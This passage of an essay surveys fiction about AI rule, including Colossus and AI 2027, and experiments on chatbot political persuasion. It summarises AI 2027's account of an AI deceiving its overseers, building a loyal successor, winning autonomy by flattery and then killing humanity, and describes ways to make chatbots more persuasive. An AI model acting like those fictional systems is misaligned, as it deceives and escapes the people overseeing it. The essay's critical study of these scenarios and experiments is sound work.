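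He has traded five million people's security for freedom without asking them. His mandate is no better than Multivac's, since nobody alive chose the computer's rule, which began as a rescue, or voted on ending it. Noreen may be right to argue for practice, but the survivors now have to learn to run the world while they depend on it, with no backup.

### Giving power away and having it taken

In the works discussed so far, the machines gain control without a battle. Hannes Alfvén, a Swedish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1970, made the process almost bureaucratic in *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966), published under the name Olof Johannesson. According to a page on the charity-funding site Manifund, the book began as a bedtime story and later stirred debate among Swedish politicians and intellectuals. Its narrator, who may be a computer, tells the history of the world. In an excerpt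 on the art site Rhizome, the narrator explains that nature couldn't make computers directly and had to take a "lengthy, troublesome detour" through life on Earth, including humanity.

Schlock Value's 2013 review *The End of Man? by Olof Johannesson (Hannes Alfvén)* describes how voting ends in the book. Computers rank the possible measures from best to worst, and the citizens vote on them. Since the computers know best, people get into the habit of choosing option one, and eventually they automate the vote. Each change makes sense to the person making it, because if the ranking has been right a thousand times, studying the options is a waste of time, and so is pressing the button. But once everybody votes for option one, the result contains no information about what anyone thinks, and a measure ranked first by mistake would win by the same margin as a good one.

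According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Johannesson, Olof*, human interference causes a great disaster after a period of prosperity, and the computers then build a world that the surviving people cannot understand. By the end, citizens can therefore no longer withdraw the consent they gave at the start. The narrator, who may be a computer, considers the outcome a success. The cover text of the 1969 American paperback, which Schlock Value reproduces, instead hints at a plot by the computers and promises a "nightmare battle" with the last humans.

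Neal Asher, a British novelist, calls the AI takeover in his Polity series the Quiet War, though a history by one of his characters calls even the word "war" overdramatic. In a passage from *Brass Man* quoted in the essay *Quiet War* (2026), AIs gradually take political and military power from leaders whom the public already despised. People soon realise that the AIs are "better at running everything", and comfortable people don't revolt. The essay considers this much more realistic than a war with killer robots. The case for the AIs is that they keep crime low and extend lives by centuries, while the human governments they displaced did neither. But the passage also uses the word "usurpation". The public accepted the AIs after they had taken over, which is weaker consent than choosing them, and the AIs deal ruthlessly with anyone who breaks their rules.

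Iain M. Banks offers the most attractive version in his Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987. The Culture is a galactic civilisation with no money and almost no laws, in which vastly intelligent machines called Minds run the ships and artificial worlds. Its citizens can have nearly anything they want. In his essay "A Few Notes on the Culture" (1994), Banks says that anybody may call a vote on any issue at any time and that every citizen has one vote. People can also leave. When the majority voted for war against the Idirans, a religious empire, a large minority broke away and went on living as before.

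Banks's Culture answers the objections to Asimov's Machines better than Calvin does. Citizens know who runs their world, can vote against it, and can leave if they dislike the result. The Minds also have no reason to exploit anyone, since nothing that humans could produce is scarce. Banks answers the fear that comfort would make life worthless by giving people worthwhile lives of art, sport, study and love affairs. Still, no human could run one of the Culture's worlds, so citizens keep their rights only as long as the Minds choose to respect them. The Minds also keep secrets. In *Excession* (1996), a group of them conspires to manoeuvre a cruel neighbouring species into a war without asking the citizens.

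In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), a computer takes power by force, using weapons that a government gave it. The President of the United States of North America hands control of the country's nuclear missiles to Colossus, a computer designed by Professor Charles Forbin. Its builders seal it inside a mountain so that nobody can interfere with it, because a defence that a frightened leader could switch off would not deter an enemy. Colossus then discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands to be connected to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers use their missiles to make them restore it. Together they take over the world. Colossus keeps Forbin under constant surveillance, promises an end to war and hunger, and predicts that he will come to love it, though Forbin says he never will.

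The President agreed to delegate a narrow role to Colossus, but it became a ruler. Voters were never consulted, and the engineers had deliberately removed every means of reversing the decision, as a safety feature. Colossus offers many of the same benefits as Asimov's Machines and differs largely in ruling by threat. Because the threats are open, Forbin knows exactly who has taken power and when, and he can hate it and plot against it, while most people in Byerley's world don't know that there is anything to resist. Hollywood preferred visible takeovers. The 2004 film *I, Robot* gives the Machines' reasoning to a computer called V.I.K.I., which sends robots into the streets to enforce a curfew.

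### AI prime ministers and AI advisers

Ray Nayler contrasts voluntary and forced rule in *Where the Axe Is Buried* (2025). Western European countries have agreed to replace human government with AI prime ministers, which are supposed to be more efficient, objective and peaceful. In the authoritarian Federation, a human President rules without the people's consent and stays in power by moving his mind into one new body after another. Then one of the AIs begins to malfunction, and the crisis threatens to spread across the West. Both systems have removed the ordinary ways of changing a country's leader, so the characters turn to assassination, sabotage and improvised rescue.

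*AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a forecast written as a story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of the design of their successors. In the autumn of 2027, researchers find evidence that one system, Agent-4, has been deceiving them, and a whistleblower leaks the evidence. A committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor only about two months behind. The story then splits into two endings, and in the darker one the committee keeps using the system.

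Some quick fixes make the warning signs fade. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to be loyal to itself, and Agent-5 tries to win the officials' trust. It first shows the committee impressive abilities and immediately useful technology. It argues that these serve the national interest, the company's investors and the members' own ambitions, and it quietly promises to help the members gain power and respect. Those who take its advice do become more effective politicians, which makes it more appealing to the others. To the members who still distrust it, Agent-5 talks about China and says that the safest course is to give it a little more autonomy at a time. Everybody agrees that giving it control of the armed forces would go too far, but letting it conduct research, respond to threats and place copies of itself throughout the government seems modest by comparison.

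People outside the committee have little reason to object. Jobs disappear, but AI-advised officials manage the change so well and generously that most people don't mind. The experts who predicted disaster look foolish when none arrives. Leaders still appear to be in charge, and asking whether the AIs can be trusted comes to seem rude. In 2030 the AI, which no longer needs people, kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

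Agent-5 passes the test that officials apply to a human adviser, which is whether the advice works. A loyal system and one waiting for its chance would both pass, so a long run of good advice couldn't show the committee which kind it had. The officials consented to each step, but on false information, and voters never decided on the handover. For a few months, the committee could still have refused and reversed the handover. The story depends on some strong assumptions, above all that an AI becomes vastly better than people at nearly everything within about a year, and that its persuasion rarely fails.

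In the other ending, the committee slows down, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it off. OpenBrain replaces it with systems whose reasoning people can read, then develops them into an obedient superintelligence. Humanity survives and grows rich, but the committee now controls the most powerful system in the world, and nobody elected its handful of executives and officials to that job.

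## Does fiction change what the public and policymakers think about AI?

In most of these stories people lose power without a fight. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether a more familiar kind of science fiction, about robots that kill, changes political opinions. Their paper "Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?" (2018) concerns autonomous weapons, which attack targets without waiting for a human order. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents of the ban accuse the campaigners of using film clichés to scare the public.

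In a survey summarised on Good Authority, a political science site, Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which hit films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half the sample answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered it afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's views. Neither the order nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and those who had seen the most were even more opposed when the film question came first.

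People choose how much science fiction to watch, so heavy viewers may oppose the weapons because of their age, their politics or their interest in technology. The researchers controlled the order of the questions, so its effect is better evidence of cause, but it shows only that reminding fans of the films strengthened their opinions during a survey. The survey found no effect on everyone else, but it could easily have missed a three-point effect. With about 500 people in each half, the difference between the halves on a yes-or-no question has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points.

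Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words. Most gave moral or tactical reasons, and Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans fear the weapons themselves. In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that the label did not change support for a ban, though it seemed to affect media coverage of the campaign. Fiction could therefore influence politics through journalists even if it does not change most voters' opinions.

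### What people take from the stories

Stories might also affect what people can imagine, which a question about support or opposition would not measure. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) asked 60 students in Budapest, none taking a science or technology degree, to describe very good and very bad futures with AI and robots, and separately asked what they expected to happen. The researchers interviewed half in 2021–22, before ChatGPT came out, and half in 2024–25.

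Fifty of the 60 interviewees brought up science fiction without prompting. One man said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight interviewees said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had also mentioned it.

The students described bad futures vividly, with scenes from films, while their good futures were vague or offered only more convenience, such as robots that do the dishes. Most thought science fiction exaggerated real problems, and they expected any disaster to be a century or two away. Only two called it highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. Vicsek and Pinter warn that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film plot. The students in the later interviews relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. The sample is small and unrepresentative,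 and a student who mentions *The Matrix* may only be illustrating a fear she already had.

Stories can also widen the range of dangers that people think of. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which one group got a story about AI in healthcare, another got a story and discussed it, and a control group got neither. The researchers sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types. In the control group, damage to health, loss of services and invasion of privacy made up nearly four-fifths of the answers.

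The researchers measured variety with Shannon entropy, which rises as answers spread more evenly over more types. Entropy was 2.329 in the control group, 2.927 with the story alone and 3.701 with story and discussion, equivalent to answers spread evenly over about five, eight and thirteen types. Political and civic harms came up only in the group that discussed the story, so the conversation may matter more than the fiction. People who name a harm don't necessarily expect it or want a law against it.

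Some fiction makes people warmer towards machines. The psychologist Markus Appel and colleagues showed participants either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a control film. The robot film gave viewers a clearer understanding of such robots, which was associated with a more favourable response to them.

None of these studies tested stories about AI running a government. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes a way to do so, which is to simulate a future technology, randomly assign participants to different versions of it and measure how they think and behave. For example, people could spend a week applying for benefits from a simulated AI office, with half of them able to appeal to a human. Rahwan and his colleagues acknowledge that such experiments face serious threats to validity. A participant who loses a simulated benefit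 may react much more calmly than someone who loses a real one and can't pay the rent.

### Hopes, fears and the question of control

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) is a survey of 300 works of fiction and non-fiction by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who found four hopes about AI, each with a matching fear. People hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity. They hope to be free of work but fear becoming redundant. They hope that AI will satisfy their desires but fear that people will stop needing one another. They also hope for powerful new means of defence and security but fear that the machines will enslave or destroy them. Each hope turns into its matching fear when people lose control of the machines, so a machine that had freed them from work would then make them redundant.

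Stories of machine government fit best under the hope of freedom from work and the fear of redundancy. The Shanghai governor in "The Evitable Conflict", who enjoys having little to do in his post, represents the hope. The rebels who call their lives under Multivac worthless represent the fear. *Colossus* belongs under the hope of defence and the fear of enslavement. Forster's characters, who live alone in underground rooms, represent the fear that people will no longer need one another.

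The persuasion stories are harder to classify because some people keep control while others lose it. Tegmark's Omega Team controls Prometheus throughout the opening story, so the team's hope of power has come true. But the viewers whose votes Prometheus steers have lost control to other people. Asking whether "humans" control the machine would miss that loss.

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) drew on four workshops with more than 150 experts, including politicians and policymakers. It concludes that popular portrayals in the English-speaking West tend to give AI a humanlike body and to be extremely hopeful or fearful. One reason is that film and television need bodies on screen, and human actors can play robots. It is harder for an actor to portray a system that allocates steel or drafts laws. The report names Forster, Heinlein and Banks among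 the exceptions.

The report also warns that exaggerated hopes and fears may misinform debate and affect the funding and regulation of AI. The warning is plausible, but it is based on what experts said at the workshops, and the report says it is not a systematic review of research.

### An argument from "The Evitable Conflict"

Policy writers also use fiction to make their case. Andrew Sorota's 2025 essay in *Noema* magazine, *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, opens with Asimov's four Machines and their deliberate errors. Sorota is head of research at the office of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. He thinks the greater danger is that people will quietly come to rely on AI to decide for them as well as to assist them.

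He argues that AI fits easily into habits that are older than it. Citizens vote every few years and leave most decisions to officials and experts, which he calls a "paradigm of deference". A busy office adopts an algorithm's recommendation as the default, then as the rule, and eventually the clerk who could overrule it forgets how. His main example is the Dutch benefits system, whose automated checks led to more than 20,000 families being falsely accused of fraud.

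Sorota then borrows an idea from Francis Fukuyama, who took it from Hegel, that people want the political order to recognise them as free and equal as well as look after them. A machine, he argues, can neither respect nor disrespect anyone. Better explanations of its decisions would not solve this, he says, because "a decision explained is still a decision imposed." He would rather use AI to help citizens deliberate. Taiwan's vTaiwan platform, for instance, sorts thousands of public comments to show where people agree and disagree, and the participants make the recommendations themselves. He accepts that governing this way would be slower.

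Asimov's story helps this argument because the Machines govern so well. A reader who objects to a faulty benefits system may only want a better one. But the Machines have ended war and unemployment, so anyone who still objects to them needs a reason other than incompetence. Like a thought experiment in philosophy, the story isolates the question of whether people lose something important when they no longer make the decisions.

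Because Asimov made up the events, the story cannot show that a real system would govern that well, that officials would defer to it or that citizens would mind. Sorota also presents the reason for the errors as a fact that Byerley learns, but in the story it is only Susan Calvin's guess.

The Dutch case also raises a different problem from Asimov's. The families suffered because the accusations were false, and accurate checks would have spared them, while the Machines would be just as troubling if they never made a mistake. The scandal is good evidence that offices can rely too much on automated systems, but it does little to show that a flawless system would still wrong the people it governs. For that, Sorota depends on the argument about recognition, and a critic could reply that many claimants would rather get the right payment on time than deal with a person.

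### Does fiction point at the wrong danger?

Sorota complains that dramatic dangers get the headlines. Other critics blame fiction, saying that stories about rebellious machines teach people to watch the machine and overlook the company that owns it or the ministry that uses it. If an automated benefits system turns down valid claims, people watching for a rebellious machine may not ask who bought the system and who set its rules.

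Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought popular stories distract the public from what AI can do now, and that talk of superintelligence may distract from more pressing issues. Vicsek and Pinter found some support for this in their interviews, where the bad futures that came up were overwhelmingly about uprisings and the collapse of civilisation.

The complaint is wrong about fiction in general. In each of the following works, the technology does what its users want, and the danger comes from those users: state advertisers in "The Mold of Yancy", political consultants in *The 480*, investors in *Interface*, an industry lobby in "Liking What You See" and the unelected committee in the happier ending of *AI 2027*.

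The complaint is stronger against the few best-known films. The Budapest students talked about *Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*. One student cited *WALL-E*, in which a corporation has run the whole world, but she took from it the idea of people sitting at home with nothing useful to do.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether vivid fears of AI crowd out other concerns. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, while a control group read none.

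The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms, such as bias and job losses, did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third experiment.

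This is good evidence against a simple version of the complaint, at least for headlines that people read once. A lifetime of watching films could have a different effect. Survey respondents can also give every danger a high score without having to choose between them, but a parliament has limited time and a regulator has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle whether institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention are affected.

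The institutional version of the complaint depends on several claims all being true. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes them as claims about public discussion of extinction, not about fiction. One is that such discussion increased hype and investment in AI. But the release of ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which then caused the worry. More investment also would not necessarily draw attention away from present harms.

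Specialists, too, seem to worry about more than rebellious machines. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, 23.5 per cent put the centralisation of power among their three main concerns for 2025 to 2030. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 per cent.

### From stories to policy

None of these studies shows fiction changing a law, a budget or an official's decision about AI. They measured what members of the public said in surveys and interviews, or collected experts' opinions.

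The political scientists Daniel and Musgrave argue that fiction gives people "synthetic experiences" that later shape how they think about real events. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money presented their work in 2018 under the title *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy*. Clancy's thrillers are about soldiers and spies, so even convincing evidence of their influence would not settle whether fiction about AI has a similar effect.

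Carpenter's *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) came closer to policymaking. She interviewed leading advocates in the campaign against killer robots and observed its events. She noted that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely examine it with observational data. Her study followed the people lobbying governments, so it leaves open what officials did with the stories they heard.

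Officials know some of the stories. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal says that a 100-page US Navy report referred to Asimov's laws of robotics, which she finds "slightly terrifying" because the laws are a storytelling device. But the reference doesn't show that the Navy would have reached different conclusions without Asimov. To show that, a researcher would need drafts from before and after the story came up, or officials who could say what it changed. The researcher would also have to rule out the possibility that the officials had already made up their minds and picked the story to illustrate their view.

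## Can a conversation with AI change political opinions and actions?

Short conversations with a chatbot change political opinions, at least among paid study participants. In the large experiments published since December 2025, the effect ranged from two or three points on a choice between presidential candidates to more than ten points on single policies. Chatbots have also persuaded people to sign petitions and give away small sums of money. When one team followed up with its participants months later, most of the change in opinion had disappeared.

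### Choosing between candidates

In December 2025 *Nature* published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Hause Lin and colleagues. Before the 2024 US presidential election, the researchers asked 2,306 Americans how likely they were to vote for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for one of the two. They instructed the chatbot to be respectful, keep to the facts and fit its arguments to the participant's stated political preferences. According to Nature Asia's press summary, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

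Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same issue, that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100 after three rounds of messages. This average doesn't show how many people changed sides. Among a hundred people, it would rise by 3 points if everyone moved from 40 to 43, with nobody changing sides, or if three people jumped from 0 to 100 and the rest stayed where they were.

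The effect was larger among people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate than among existing supporters. Conversations about policy were more persuasive than conversations about personality. The researchers found similar effects around the 2025 elections in Canada, where the chatbots argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, where they argued for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki.

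In Massachusetts, the team ran the test on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and the effect reached double digits on the same scale. A likely reason for the larger effect is that most Americans had held an opinion of Trump for years, while few had given much thought to psychedelics. If so, chatbots would have the most influence on questions that are new to voters, such as whether an AI system should award a town's contracts.

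Lin and his colleagues conclude that dialogues with AI "can meaningfully change voter attitudes and voting intentions", as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). The word "intentions" fits the evidence, because participants reported what they meant to do, and some may have changed their minds again before election day.

### Hundreds of issues and nineteen models

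The other paper of that month, in *Science*, measured opinions on policies. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) describe three experiments with 76,977 responses from adults in the United Kingdom, recruited on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. A summary of the *Science* version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, counts 42,357 participants, so some people probably took part more than once.

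Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models, and then rated the statement again. The model argued for one side of one of 707 issues, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the conversations lasted an average of seven turns and nine minutes.

The average persuasion effect across all the versions tested was 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed with the statement. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but its studies were much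 smaller and could more easily have missed a difference of three points.

Larger models were more persuasive, and the effect grew by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. Post-training, the training developers give a model after it has learned to predict text, could matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size, released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points.

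The researchers also tried their own post-training. They trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind, then had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Someone with a modest budget could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without help from a leading AI company.

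To estimate how persuasive current models could be, the researchers looked for the best combination of model, instructions, training and personal data. They used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, and in those the effect was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed. The estimate comes from conversations already in the data, and nobody has yet tested in a new experiment whether a chatbot built with that combination would do as well.

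### Against campaign advertisements

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared how well chatbots and campaign advertisements persuade people. They recruited 12,988 people on Prolific in August 2025 and assigned some of them to the question of whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that a US state charges its own residents. Of these, one group watched a 30- to 60-second advertisement in favour, another talked with a chatbot that argued the same case, and a control group watched a non-political video.

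The advertisement raised the share of people in favour of the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. These figures cannot be compared directly with Hackenburg's, which measure average movement along a scale.

On the other issue, the federal minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. The researchers instead used a figure from one of their earlier experiments, adjusted for differences between the two samples. They estimated 5.9 points for the advertisement against 13.6 for the chatbots. This is weaker evidence than the immigration result, the only one based on randomly assigning people to the advertisement or the chatbot.

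Even there, people spent much longer with the chatbots than with the advertisement. The median conversation had seven turns, with 614 words from the chatbot, while the advertisement lasted a minute. The experiment shows that a conversation persuades more than an advertisement among people who sit through both, and the researchers paid participants to do so.

In November 2025 the team tested newer models on 6,157 people, with the models always arguing against the participant's view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect at 18.7 points, ahead of GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The margins of error on these averages are wide, but the order was the same on both issues. An earlier Claude model had also come first in August.

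### Against expert human persuaders

Older research gave little reason to expect AI to be more persuasive than people. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes an analysis by Huang and Wang that combined 121 randomised experiments and found no difference between AI and human communicators in their effect on perceptions, attitudes or behaviour. The AI systems in those experiments were mostly much weaker than the models of 2025 and 2026.

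*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 paper by several of the *Science* study's researchers and others, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policies, then exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told them which it was. The AI was one of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic.

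The researchers recruited three groups of skilled opponents. They held a three-week persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. They hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

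| Human persuaders | Number | Their persuasion effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters were members of the original group who came back for two sessions of four hours each. They could talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. They went on to write longer messages with about half as many claims again. Their effect rose by only a point, which could have been chance. (AI's lead over them comes from the second experiment alone, while the other rows pool the first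 three.)

The researchers estimated how persuasive each human persuader was, and even the best was 4 points below the AI average. They made 318 of these estimates, counting the coached debaters twice. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

The chat rules may have made persuasion harder for the humans. They could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and they were writing to strangers. The canvassers, who talk to people for a living, had to do it in writing. A doctor or friend whom the participant already trusted might have done better, as might a good canvasser on the doorstep.

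### What makes the chatbot persuasive

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited its speed and message length. In the first experiment, the debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. In the second, the researchers made one version of the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep its messages to about the debaters' length. Its lead fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

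So the AI did better than a well-prepared debater because it said more in the available time; word for word, it was no better. The restricted version made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted one. Participants also rated the restricted version lower, especially on the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. Ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell about half as much. But the restriction changed speed, length and the number of claims at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

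The *Science* experiments suggest that the claims a model makes are what persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight sets of instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, listen at length before arguing, or simply be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the instruction simply to be persuasive. Appealing to moral values and listening at length both did worse than that simple instruction. On average, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

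In the later comparison with human experts, the number of claims also predicted which humans were more persuasive. The researchers fitted persuasion to the logarithm of the number of claims. In this model, each extra claim adds less than the one before, so going from 10 claims to 20 adds as much as going from 20 to 40.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* offers three explanations for why more claims would persuade people, but does not establish which is right. The first is that each claim may add a little weight. The second is that a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. For example, someone deciding whether an AI system should award her town's contracts might be unmoved by a dozen claims about savings but change her mind after one about bribery. The third is that people may take a large number of arguments as a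 sign that the case must be strong, without weighing any of them. In the first two cases the chatbot informs people if its claims are true, whereas in the third it mostly impresses them.

Chen and colleagues found evidence against a simple version of this account. They gave chatbots the same instructions to supply facts and saw no overall gain in persuasion. In the first experiment, the chatbots' effect on immigration was 19.6 points with the instructions and 21.0 without them, and on the minimum wage it was 13.9 with them and 13.3 without. In the second experiment, the instructions cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were slightly more persuasive with them.

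The team then had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Suggesting a concrete action, such as phoning a state representative, had the strongest connection with how far people moved, while citing sources and numbers had none. But the researchers didn't control which techniques the chatbots used, and a chatbot may suggest phoning a representative only once the other person has begun to agree.

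The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because telling a model to use facts is different from counting the claims it makes. A newer model may fill its replies with facts without being told to, and telling it to might only make it duller. The experiment that slowed the AI down is better evidence that the number of claims matters than any comparison of instructions. But it comes from the group that first proposed the explanation, and no independent team has repeated it yet.

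### What personal data add

Many fears about AI in politics concern messages built from a voter's personal data. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) explains why language models might make such targeting more powerful. Campaigns used to have to profile each voter and write for each type, and the voter couldn't answer back. A chatbot could remove the need for that work and let the voter reply.

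So far, the measured gain in persuasion from personalizing an AI's messages is small. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of their models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in later experiments added facts such as age, education and party. They used this information in the models' instructions, in training and in choosing replies. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added as much as one point. Argyle and colleagues had also found that targeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

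Despite these results, it may still matter whether a chatbot adapts to the person. A chatbot without a file on someone still answers her objections, so the experiments measured what the file added to a conversation that was already personal. The files also contained little compared with what a commercial assistant may know about someone who has confided in it for a year.

### Persuasion and accuracy

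Hackenburg and colleagues found that changes that made chatbots more persuasive usually made their claims less accurate. They had a language model with web search check 466,769 of the chatbots' claims, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as more accurate than not. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than its predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower.

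In the 500 conversations chosen as the most persuasive, the chatbots made an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate. Across all conversations, they averaged 5.6 claims, of which 16.0 per cent were inaccurate. Multiplying these averages gives roughly six or seven false claims and fifteen true ones per conversation in the most persuasive group, compared with about one false claim and five true ones overall.

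LSE's press release *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) says that the most persuasive arguments tend to be the least accurate, but the experiments do not show that false arguments persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. Across all the versions they tested, false claims gave no extra advantage after the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation for the lower accuracy is that a model pushed to produce more facts runs short of accurate ones and produces inaccurate ones instead.

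The trade-off between accuracy and persuasion isn't inevitable. When the team trained models to imitate conversations that had worked well, the share of accurate claims rose by nearly 5 percentage points and persuasion stayed about the same. In the comparison with human experts, accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the experts. Developers could probably make models quite accurate without making them much less persuasive.

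In all three countries in the *Nature* experiments, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones, although all had instructions to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what the models "know". If so, two campaigns that gave their chatbots identical instructions could unintentionally mislead voters to different degrees.

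In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no connection with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as closely linked as true ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

People seem to respond to what they believe about the speaker. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to persuade people with a mistaken belief about economics to accept the view of academic economists. It was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. That reaction could protect voters from a partisan chatbot, but it could also lead them to reject a correct explanation from a chatbot with a reputation for taking sides.

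### How long the change lasts

A month after the first *Science* experiment, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the *Nature* experiments, about a third remained after a month. The longest follow-up is from September 2026, when the researchers who had compared AI with human experts contacted their participants again. In that follow-up, 2,782 people rated the same policies five to ten months after their conversations.

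Among those people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI still led by about 1.5 points. The researchers had registered a plan in advance for the experiments but not for this follow-up, so it deserves a little more caution.

A common doubt about such experiments is that participants only tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. That would not easily explain the small effect that remained after ten months, because few people would remember to do it for so long. For a campaign, it matters more that most of the effect faded, because a single conversation in January would have little effect on a vote in November. Repeated conversations might maintain or strengthen the effect, but nobody has tested that properly.

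### Signing and giving

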